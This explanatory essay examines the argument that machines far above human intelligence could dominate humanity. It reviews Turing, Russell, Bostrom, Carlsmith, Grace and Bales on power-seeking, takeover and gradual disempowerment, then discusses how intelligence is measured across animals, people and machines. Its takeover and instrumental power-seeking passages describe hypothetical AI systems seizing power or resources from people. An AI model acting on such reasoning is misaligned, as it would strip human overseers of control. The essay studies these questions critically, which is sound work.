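# Intelligence beyond the human range, and whether greater intelligence brings domination

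## What is the argument from superior intelligence to domination?

The argument from superior intelligence to domination is one of the oldest reasons for fearing artificial intelligence (AI). According to the argument, machines could become far more intelligent than any human, and whoever has so large a lead can end up controlling everyone else. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would probably not take long to outstrip human powers, and that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces the prediction to the conundrum of how people can keep power, forever, over machines more powerful than themselves. He reasons that intelligence gives people power over other species, and that they are going to build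 machines with more of it.

Written out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Machines can far exceed the human range, which is the spread of performance from the weakest to the best human performers.
2. A party with a large enough lead in intelligence can dominate the rest.
3. So such machines could dominate humanity.

These arguments are about what machines could do, not what they would want. A system could be able to dominate but have no inclination to, so concluding that it will dominate requires a further premise about its goals. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, separates ability from goals. She outlines the usual case for catastrophe in three parts, of which only the last concerns ability: superhuman systems would probably pursue goals, those goals would be bad by human standards, and the systems would be capable of taking control of the future from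 humans.

People usually defend the premise about goals by arguing that power helps with almost any objective, so a machine that plans well has a reason to acquire it whatever its goal. Grace replies that a machine can reliably push toward an outcome without seizing every opportunity to bring it about. She imagines one that tidies a house using a huge set of reflexes and never looks for strange new ways to tidy. Either side could be right whether or not intelligence brings domination.

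### Where the two premises come from

The best-known picture used to support premise 1 is a line with four marks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used it in lectures and published it in 2008 in *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that in everyday life people picture intelligence as a scale running from the "village idiot" up to Einstein. His own scale has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein bunched near the left end, and the line continues to the right. He put Einstein and the village idiot close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences. In brain design, he argued, they are much closer to each other than either is to a chimpanzee.

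The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged "way off on the right." Yudkowsky was astonished, because his own line ended with planet-sized brains from science fiction. He admitted in the same essay that arguing from science fiction is a fallacy, so the length of the line illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it.

The line also has no units. In the comments on the essay at Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon pointed out that one could plot how much design effort a mind takes or how much it can accomplish. The gap between two humans is plainly tiny compared with the gap between a human and a chimpanzee if the scale is design effort, but less plainly so if it is accomplishment. Yudkowsky agreed that the scales are different but doubted that they would diverge as much as his commenters thought.

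Premise 1 requires only that there is room for intelligence above Einstein's level, so it would hold even if the human range turned out to be wide. The width of the range matters more for how quickly machines would go from weak human performance to the best. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the inference that machines would cross the range quickly because human brains are similar.

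Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a more physical reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human range. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Joseph Carlsmith reports Bostrom's comparison of brains and computers in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer's clock can tick two billion times, about ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at some hundreds of metres a second, while light travels at 300 million, about a million times faster. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These ratios compare only components, and a chip that switches ten million times faster than a neuron does not necessarily think ten million times faster, let alone better.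 The comparison makes it hard to believe that the human brain is at a physical limit, but it does not establish how much better a machine could do at any particular task.

The standard support for premise 2 is an analogy with other apes, which Russell named the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). As Campanella (2024) retells it, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage around ten million years ago, and humans, with their bigger brains, now decide what happens to gorillas. Russell worries about whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside substantially more intelligent machines (quoted in a Cato Institute review of the book). Richard Ngo's "second species argument" (2020) draws on the same comparison.

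By 2022 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070 at more than 10%. He still judges the analogy "suggestive, but far from airtight." He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Human control over other species also has limits, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for that control, given how much people owe to accumulated culture.

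He gives most weight to another difference, which is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will be able to control much of how they build and empower machines. That is a reason to hope that things never get that far, but it does not refute premise 2. The mice are the harder case for defenders of premise 2, because there a real lead in intelligence did not bring control.

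### Four possible positions

A person can accept or reject either premise whatever they think of the other, and this leaves four positions.

The first is to accept both, as Russell, Bostrom and Yudkowsky do. Domination by machines is then a real possibility, and whether it happens depends on the machines' goals and on what people do beforehand.

Others accept that machines can become far more intelligent than people but doubt that domination follows. Grace guesses that there is "a lot" of headroom (the distance between the best human performance and the best possible), though she calls the question open. But she knows of no reason to think that a lead in intelligence must eventually beat leads in money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness. Windows on Theory's *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) similarly predicts an algorithm with an IQ of 300 "surely soon",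 but notes that the individuals who changed the course of history typically had more than intelligence to help them. It also sides with the alarmists about deploying technology whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, so someone can doubt premise 2 without thinking AI is safe.

One can also reject premise 1 and keep premise 2, holding that a vastly cleverer species would run the planet if it existed, but that engineers will not build one. Several writers attack premise 1 without taking a stand on premise 2. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), cites Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that machines with general intelligence are impossible, but he finds that their case falls short of settled consensus. In an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, a critic compared superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which can be defined but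 not built. Kevin Kelly, on his site The Technium, writes that he sees no evidence for the assumption that intelligence can expand without limit. Premise 1 is a weaker claim than the one Kelly rejects, since it requires only that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, which is compatible with a limit.

Finally, someone can reject both claims, and hold that intelligence cannot go far beyond the best human minds and that the extra intelligence would bring little power. Any danger from machines would then have to come from something else, such as malfunction or the people who use them.

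The premises are independent, but the conclusion follows only if the lead that machines can actually get is at least as large as the lead needed for domination. If people are close to the best possible performance at the tasks that confer power, premise 2 could be true of some enormous gap but irrelevant to any machine that anyone could build. As it stands, premise 2 is also nearly impossible to refute, because its defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the lead was too small.

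### What "intelligence" has to mean

A careless definition of intelligence can settle premise 2 before anyone looks at the evidence. Russell explains that AI research came to define intelligence as rationality, so that the better a machine is at choosing actions likely to bring about its goals, the more intelligent it is. He defines power as "the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others." These definitions are nearly the same. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many domains, premise 2 comes close to the claim that those who are much better at achieving their goals will achieve them.

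If intelligence is defined as the ability to impose one's will, Stalin must rank among the great geniuses of history, far ahead of any physicist, because he imposed his will on an enormous country for a quarter of a century. Hardly anyone uses the word "intelligence" that way. When people imagine a superintelligence, they have in mind something astonishingly good at working things out rather than a more effective dictator.

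The definition only moves the difficulty to premise 1. The evidence that machines can surpass people comes from tasks such as games, calculation and examinations, which test skill at cognitive problems. It does not show that a machine can outdo people at achieving its goals in a world full of laws, armies and rival interests. If "intelligence" means problem-solving in premise 1 and goal achievement in premise 2, the conclusion does not follow.

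In what follows, intelligence means how well a system solves cognitive problems, apart from the resources, authority and allies it has. Carlsmith similarly uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and explicitly sets aside the broader notion of achieving objectives. He grants that intelligence in this sense has many dimensions, but one system can still have more of it overall, just as a mansion can be preferable to a shack even though houses differ in many ways. Russell is warier of a single scale for machines, because a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, while the reverse is true of a chess program.

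The narrower meaning covers solving puzzles, but also guessing a rival's intentions, planning a campaign and finding the words to win someone over, since these are all cognitive problems. Stalin's cunning therefore counts as part of his intelligence, but his secret police do not. In this sense of the word, premise 2 is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

### Power, disempowerment and domination

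The argument's conclusion also depends on what "power" means. In the broad sense, power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, whatever its source. Bales's paper divides this into power-to, the capacity to take a wide range of actions, and power-over, which is roughly the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do.

One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients gain as well. Power-over is always exercised over someone, but it need not be wrong. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides on the team's training and positions, with the players' consent and for their good. He uses "domination" only for illegitimate power-over.

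The argument also shifts between two senses of "power", much as it does with "intelligence". The standard reason to expect machines to seek power is that power is useful for nearly any goal, which is a claim about power-to, the ability to bring things about. But one side's gain must be the other's loss only when power means domination. The inference from "machines will gain power" to "humans will lose it" switches between these senses, and Bales calls it invalid.

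Bales then tries to repair the argument. Machines might take power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching the machines off or building competitors. This requires the machines' abilities to fall in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where they are strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that human labour is worthless to them and human resistance no threat. Force must also work better than trade, which is far from obvious when war harms even the victor and people would have AI systems of their own to help them. If Bales is right, the motive to dominate people for labour or safety weakens once the machines' lead in intelligence passes some point.

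Machines might instead take the land, energy and materials that people live on. This route requires machines with goals so large and far-reaching that no quantity of resources is enough. It does not require a Goldilocks zone, because the machines would not need to want anything from people or fear them.

People can lose power without anyone dominating them. Bales uses "incapacitation" for the loss of the ability to build a decent life, and "disenfranchisement" for the loss of human influence over where civilisation goes. He imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while machines shape the rest of the galaxy. These humans may live well and run their own affairs, but they have no say in the larger course of events. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss, in which AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the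 state, and people's influence over these weakens without an abrupt takeover. Such a world might be very bad, but it would not by itself show that superior intelligence dominates, since people could gradually hand their influence to systems that never took it by force or cunning.

Domination here means lasting control over another party's fate and resources against its will. This definition differs slightly from that of Bales, who asks whether the control is legitimate. Whether control is lasting and against the party's will is easier to check against history and biology. Harming someone or winning one contest is not enough to count as domination. A virus can kill millions of people without controlling them, and a program can beat the world chess champion without controlling the champion's life.

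Bales leaves the matter "unsettled." He thinks the case that humans would be disempowered is relatively strong if some machines are radically more capable than people, have very broad goals and pursue power without limit, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

### Three measures

Evidence on either premise is usually an IQ score, a correlation or an Elo rating. These measure different things, and each is easy to overinterpret.

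An IQ score ranks a person against other people of the same age. Test makers convert the rank into a score on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A score of 130 is two standard deviations above the mean and higher than the scores of about 98% of people. Because the scale has no zero and no unit of intelligence, a score of 130 does not mean 30% more intelligence than a score of 100. IQ is therefore a poor measure of anything outside the ranked population. If scores followed the bell curve exactly, the highest among eight billion people would be about 195, so a machine's "IQ of 300" would not correspond to any rank among human beings.

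A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a linear relation, from −1 (a perfect negative relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive relation). If test scores and income had a correlation of 0.3, the best linear guess for someone two standard deviations above average on the test would be an income 0.6 standard deviations above average, though actual incomes would vary widely around that guess. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is linearly associated with the other, here 9%. A correlation does not show that one quantity causes the other. It also describes only the people in the sample, so a weak correlation among humans is not enough to establish what effect a lead in intelligence far outside the human range would have.

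Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, measure strength by results against opponents. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw half and a loss 0. Equal players have an expected score of 0.5 each. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, which could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Unlike IQ, the scale can continue past the best human, since machines can play people and then play each other. But both sides in chess begin with the same pieces, so a rating measures what skill is worth when resources are equal. It contains no information about how large a lead would make up for starting the game without a queen.

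## Can animals, people and machines be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

Yudkowsky ranks minds on one line from the mouse through Einstein to machines, which assumes that they all have different amounts of one quantity. Psychologists have found something like that quantity among people. Researchers dispute whether other animals have it, and attempts to define it for every possible mind have a problem with weights.

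### The general factor in people

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Factor analysis summarises these correlations, in its simplest form by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. Spearman called the common factor g, for "general". In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) write that g usually accounts for around 40% of the variation in test performance, with narrower abilities and the peculiarities of each test accounting for the rest. John Carroll's 1993 survey found strong support for g across more than 460 data sets, so g does not depend on one particular test.

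Psychologists disagree about why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. There may be one underlying capacity, perhaps close to working memory, which has an average correlation of 0.72 with g, the general factor calculated from test scores. But Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that the same pattern can arise without a single capacity, if separate abilities help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and knowing those words makes later reasoning easier.

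g describes differences between people. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* argues that g is a property of a population and doesn't measure how general any one agent is. A pocket calculator would get full marks for arithmetic and none for vocabulary, and no amount of human data could justify predicting one of those scores from the other. An IQ score is informative about a person because people who have the skills on the test tend to have many other skills too, which may not be true of machines.

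### The general factor in other animals

If other species show the same pattern, a scale that covers both mice and people looks less arbitrary. Burkart and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence. Some studies test whether individuals that do well on one task also do well on others, and some test whether species do.

The best evidence about differences between individual animals comes from mice. In a standard set of tests, a mouse learns to fear a signal, avoid a shock, follow a path, tell odours apart and find its way in a pool of water. A general factor generally explains 30% to 40% of the variation in scores, close to the human figure. Louis Matzel's group also took 21 other measurements from 43 mice, including fitness, balance and stress. The general factor correlated with several kinds of exploring, but overall activity and fear did not explain it.

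The chimpanzee results conflict. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 13 tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor, with genetic differences accounting for 53% of the variation in it. Esther Herrmann's group analysed 106 chimpanzees on a similar set of tasks in 2010 and found no such factor. But they didn't find one in human children either, which suggests that the choice of tasks or statistical method was at least partly responsible for their result.

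Comparisons between species give larger numbers. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2006) pooled nine kinds of laboratory task across 24 groups of primates and found that a single ranking, with the great apes on top, correctly predicted 85% of the species' placings. Simon Reader's group analysed published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning and similar behaviour in 62 primate species and found that one factor accounted for 65% of the variation. These figures are high partly because the samples range from lemurs to apes, and the first factor accounts for more of the variation in a more varied sample.

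*A Modular Mind?*, a 2012 study of 99 animals from seven primate species, found that no single factor explained the differences in their scores. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores were too noisy and the species too similar for a general factor to show. They may be right, but their explanation is tentative and came after the results were known.

Small samples are a problem throughout this research. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that similar searches typically used fewer than 20 animals. In three of those searches, 8, 6 and 12 of the 15 correlations between tasks were below 0.25. A later paper, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, reports that most bird species tested so far resemble mice and humans, with song sparrows as the exception.

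Other critics accept the correlations but doubt that they reveal a general ability. In a commentary on Burkart's article, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch argue that harmful mutations often damage several abilities at once. Scores on different tests would then rise and fall together even if an animal's mind consisted of separate, specialised abilities. Similarly, years of rain can damage both a car's brakes and its radio, although the two work separately. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait that could evolve. If these critics are right, g can still be used to rank one mouse against another, but it gives no reason to think that mice and pigeons have different amounts of the same ability.

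### Testing species against each other

The most direct way to compare species is to give them the same tasks. In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half on 16 tasks. The tasks covered the physical world (space, quantities and causes) and the social world (learning from others, communicating and understanding what others intend). On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees got roughly 68% right and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and both ape species about a third.

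If intelligence fell on a single scale, we would expect the children to do better on both halves of the test. They did better only on the social half, which bears on whether social learning explains human success. The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species.

The psychologist Euan Macphail had raised this kind of objection against the whole field in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982). An animal can fail a test because it is frightened, isn't hungry enough to work for the food, or can't see the display well, and Macphail argued that nobody had ruled out such explanations for the apparent differences between species. He concluded that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, and that humans stand apart because of language. Few researchers accept this conclusion. Deaner's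 ranking counts against it, because poor motivation would have to hold back the same species on task after task to produce such a ranking. But laboratory tasks may suit animals with good hands and human-like eyesight, so the ranking is not conclusive.

Differences in practice can make a comparison as misleading as differences in motivation can. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University trained chimpanzees to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In a test they published in 2007, five numerals appeared briefly before white squares covered them, and the player had to remember where each had been. When the numerals stayed up for only 210 milliseconds, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu still got about 80% of trials right and university students about 40%, but Ayumu had practised far more. When Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) trained two people on the task, both came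 to match Ayumu's accuracy. The original result therefore doesn't show that chimpanzees have better memories than people, though it is still remarkable that a chimpanzee can do this at all.

Measuring brains is one way around the trouble with tests. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel turns brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei and counts the neurons in a sample. An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human one and has about 257 billion neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. But almost all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, and its cerebral cortex has only about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in people. Counting cortical neurons therefore ranks humans above elephants, while brain size does not. But it would also rank the long-finned pilot whale above humans, based on a 2014 estimate of about 37 billion neurons in the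 whale's neocortex. Neuron counts also cannot rank a machine that has no neurons.

### Averaging over every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define a scale that would cover any agent whatever. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes in an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. An agent's score is its expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, added up with weights:

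score of agent π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

V(μ, π) is the total reward, at most 1, that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 30-bit description. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence.

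On this measure Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very low intelligence. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess has little weight in the measure because it is complex, and Deep Blue fails at nearly everything else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

Legg and Hutter could order a few simple agents like this, but they concede that it is usually hard to tell which of two complex agents ranks higher. No program can compute K exactly, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a version that people can run on real agents.

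The choice of weights is a more serious problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs the program. Changing the machine alters lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which is harmless for many purposes, but here a shift of 30 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a billion.

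Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can drastically change an agent's score. For any computable behaviour, they constructed a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment where the first departure from that behaviour means zero reward forever. With suitable machines, the chosen behaviour scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless someone finds a natural reference machine, and nobody has found one.

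### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a similar case without the mathematics in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They ask the reader to imagine sorting all cognitive tasks into types, weighting each type and combining the results into one number. A system might score 3.56 on one such model, but another model that is about as plausible will always give a very different score. They don't think better research would remove the need to choose between models, because there is no correct list of tasks to discover.

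They call human intelligence "familiar" and artificial intelligence "strange", because AI combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people do not show. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In September, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, but it got only 13% correct, compared with 89% for people. These results illustrate how uneven AI abilities are, but they may not reflect current performance because such gaps can close quickly.

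A system's ability can also be uneven within a single task. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human in ordinary play. He slowly surrounded its stones, which a decent human opponent would have noticed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against concluding from such failures that a system isn't intelligent, since people fall for optical illusions without being thought stupid. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score does not show that a machine has broad ability.

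Their case against a single number is strong. They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture, but the support for this is weaker. A different design is a reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but even a machine's weakest abilities could be above the human level. Cars and helicopters are good at different things, and both are faster than any runner. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that a radically non-human system can still be compared with people on dimensions such as planning, learning and scientific ability.

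### When the weights matter

Suppose three minds take tests of calculation, planning and reading people, each marked out of 100. Their overall ranking can depend on how much weight each test gets.

| | Calculation | Planning | Reading people | Average, calculation weighted 60% | Average, equal weights | Average, reading people weighted 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 95 | 60 | 20 | 73 | 58.3 | 43 |
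| Mind B | 60 | 70 | 55 | 61 | 61.7 | 59 |
| Mind C | 30 | 50 | 90 | 46 | 56.7 | 70 |

Two of the averages give most of the weight to one test and 20% to each of the others. The order is A, B, C when calculation gets the most weight and C, B, A when reading people does. Equal weights put B first. Each mind's performance is the same under every weighting, so the question of which is most intelligent has no answer until someone chooses the weights.

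A mind D that scored 97, 80 and 92 would beat each of the others on every test, so it would come first whatever the weights, provided that none is negative. But the size of its lead would still depend on the weights. D is ahead of A by 2 points on calculation and 72 on reading people, so its overall lead over A could be anything from 2 to 72 points.

If one mind is much better than another at nearly everything, it will rank higher under most choices of how to weight the tests. For example, if it leads by 40 points on two tests and trails by 20 on a third, the third would need more than two-thirds of the total weight to reverse the order. Critics of a single scale are right, however, that close comparisons are arbitrary, because a small change in the weights can reverse them.

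However, one agent can be "better at everything" than another only on a particular list of tasks. Leike and Hutter also proved that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) illustrates a limit on human learning with an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagines a device that scrambles the fibres of a baby's optic nerve in a fixed order. LeCun argues that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, even though the scrambled signal contains the same information.

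### What "far above human" can mean

"Far above human" can have a definite meaning even without a single scale of intelligence. It can mean that a machine outperforms the best people on every task on a stated list, by a large margin on each task's own measure, such as games won, errors made or hours taken. Such a claim can be tested without deciding how to weigh planning against memory.

For the argument about domination, the list should contain cognitive tasks that might confer power, such as planning, persuasion, research and anticipating what rivals will do. It can probably leave out reading clocks. Yampolskiy argues that an AI need not be general to be dangerous, because superiority in a few strategic domains would be enough. Whether it would be enough depends partly on how opponents respond. Pelrine kept winning because he could steer each game towards the one weakness he knew about,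 and people facing a machine with uneven abilities would have good reason to try the same.

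## How wide is the range between people?

The distance between weak human performers and the best can mean the difference in their performance, or the engineering effort needed to improve a machine from the weak level to the top one. Yudkowsky places the village idiot and Einstein close together in the engineering sense, which suggests that a machine that reached the village idiot's level would soon pass Einstein's. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a project that studies the pace of AI progress, starts from performance and finds that the human range is large compared with the space below it.

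Both could be right. AI Impacts points out that runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

### Measuring the spread

The psychologist David Wechsler, who later devised some of the most widely used IQ tests, tried to measure the range between people in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). William Stephenson's 1936 review describes the method. Wechsler collected about ninety sets of measurements, on groups of between 200 and nearly 100,000 people. For every thousand people, he left out the highest and lowest values in case they were anomalies, then divided the second-highest by the second-lowest.

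| Measurement | Ratio of the extremes |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning a substitution code | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they suppose. He thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to an enormous difference in what they produce.

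A ratio is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. IQ has no true zero, so the ratio between a high and a low score depends on how test makers set the scale. On the modern scale, the second-lowest and second-highest of a thousand people would score about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If test makers had set the average at 500 and kept the same spread in points, the ratio would be 1.2. Wechsler compared mental capacity to a volume, like the capacity of the lungs. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer disputes this comparison in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* (Genetics and Human Agency).

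Stephenson agreed that people exaggerate the human range, but he thought Wechsler would have found much bigger ratios if he had looked at more mental tests. On a two-hour intelligence test that University College London gave to about 400 students a year, scores ranged from 50 to 400, a ratio of 8. Stephenson argued that a longer test given to a wider range of people could push the ratio into the hundreds, because the slowest would still get almost nothing right. The ratio is meaningless if a test is so hard that some people score zero. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

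Training can't explain much of the variation in blood calcium, but it probably explains some of the variation in high jumping and card sorting. It should matter less for the substitution code, which everyone has to learn from scratch, yet that test has the largest ratio in the table. This is a hint that people differ more in learning than in most physical traits, although it is only one test.

In a 1957 study, the physicist William Shockley, co-inventor of the transistor, found larger gaps when he counted the papers published by researchers at American national laboratories. AI Impacts reports that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter in *The Science of Science*, explains that output followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the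 number of papers follows a bell curve. Most researchers publish very little, and a few publish many times the average. A later count of more than three million authors also fits a lognormal distribution.

Shockley's explanation for the gaps is compatible with small differences in ability. He listed eight hurdles to publishing a paper, such as finding a good problem, making progress on it, knowing when to stop, writing well and profiting from criticism. A researcher has to clear them all, so the chances of clearing each one multiply. Someone twice as good as a colleague at three of the hurdles and equal at the rest will publish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many papers. Being 30% better at all eight has about the same effect, since 1.3⁸ is roughly 8.2. Researchers could therefore differ by less than Wechsler's ratios in every ability and still differ tenfold in output.

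Formal training explains less here than it would in the general population, because everyone Shockley counted was already working in research. But how many papers someone publishes depends on more than ability. Technicians in some fields have their names on hundreds of papers, and some authors split one result across several papers. Determination is also one of Shockley's hurdles. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) examines how predictable such differences are, and finds them important but often oversold. Gaps measured after the fact also include luck.

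Chess has a better scale. AI Impacts puts human Elo ratings between about 800 for a beginner and 2800 for a world champion. With a gap of 2,000 points, the beginner's expected score is about one point in 100,000 games. Comparing this range with the range below it requires a rating for a player who picks legal moves at random, which is hard to estimate. Such a player would lose almost every game to a rated beginner, so its rating has to be worked out through a chain of progressively weaker programs, and the result depends on which programs are used. If random play is rated 0, the human range covers 2,000 of the 2,800 points between random play and the champion, or about 70%. If it is rated −1200, the human range covers half. Either figure suggests that the human range is wide, at least in Elo points.

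Much of the chess range comes from training, since beginners have hardly practised, but practice doesn't explain all of it. In *The role of domain-specific practice, handedness, and starting age in chess* (2007), Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli surveyed 104 players in Argentina. The quickest to reach master level needed about 3,000 hours of practice, and the slowest needed more than 23,000. The range between people with equal training is therefore narrower than 800 to 2800, but still substantial.

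### The argument from broken parts

Even a wide spread in human performance may tell us very little about how hard it is to build a better mind. Katja Grace argued this for AI Impacts in 2015 with an analogy to a yard full of rocket cars. The cars look alike, but some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may be a fast one with a broken fuel tank, which could be fixed in an afternoon. A hobbyist whose home-made car can't yet keep up with the slowest can't assume that once it does, it will soon match the fastest, because the hobbyist still has to invent the rocket car.

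In people, the broken parts would be harmful mutations. New ones arise in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. Suppose each child is born with one new mutation that harms thinking, and each such mutation reduces a person's expected number of children by 1%. In the simplest model, mutations build up until selection removes them as fast as they appear, which happens when the average person carries 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 of them. The number would vary by chance from person to person, with a standard deviation of 10, so nearly everyone would have between 70 and 130.

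These figures are only illustrative. The mutation rate and the strength of selection determine how many harmful mutations people carry, and the harm each one does then determines how much people differ in ability. None of these depends on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so we would see clever and slow people whether that was easy or almost impossible. In the example, even the luckiest person has about 70 harmful mutations, so the best human mind wouldn't be the limit of the human design, let alone of other designs.

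Grace grants that the spread would still be informative if the damage from a typical mutation matched the difficulty of designing a small improvement. She offers no genetic evidence that mutations explain most of the differences between people, but her argument requires only that they plausibly do. That possibility is enough to make the similarity of human brains weak evidence that a machine will cross the human range quickly.

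A commenter on Grace's essay asked whether computers, too, might quickly become better versions of the same design. Grace replied that it would be strange for engineers to have a good design but only broken copies of it. Language models have since improved in roughly the way the commenter suggested. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was far more capable than GPT-2 (2019), with almost the same architecture but more than a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A weak machine may already have most of the design of a strong one and lack only size and training, which would make it more like the broken rocket car than the home-made one.

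### Scott Alexander's explanations

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had found Yudkowsky's picture convincing until he saw AI Impacts' evidence that machines took decades to go from mediocre to world-class play. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he tried to reconcile the two. He generally likes explanations based on harmful mutations, but he thought this one didn't solve the main puzzle. Mutations may explain why people differ, but the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be immeasurably greater than that between the average person and Einstein.

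One alternative is that the brain is built for other work. It solves hard problems of motion whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander imagines a girl whose powerful gaming computer will run only Minecraft, so she builds a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. People may play chess in a similarly indirect way, and strong players may use more of the brain's real power. The human range at chess would then be wide because the worst players use hardly any of that power. Alexander himself raised self-driving cars as an objection. Driving uses the vision and coordination that brains evolved for, but in 2017 the cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

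He also considered that machines might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, which would put them in the human range on average. A self-driving car, for example, has fast reflexes and never gets lost, but may fail when there is ice or an animal on the road. He was still surprised that the average fell between the worst and best humans so often. One reader suggested that this is a selection effect, because people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance of winning, and so don't hold them for tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

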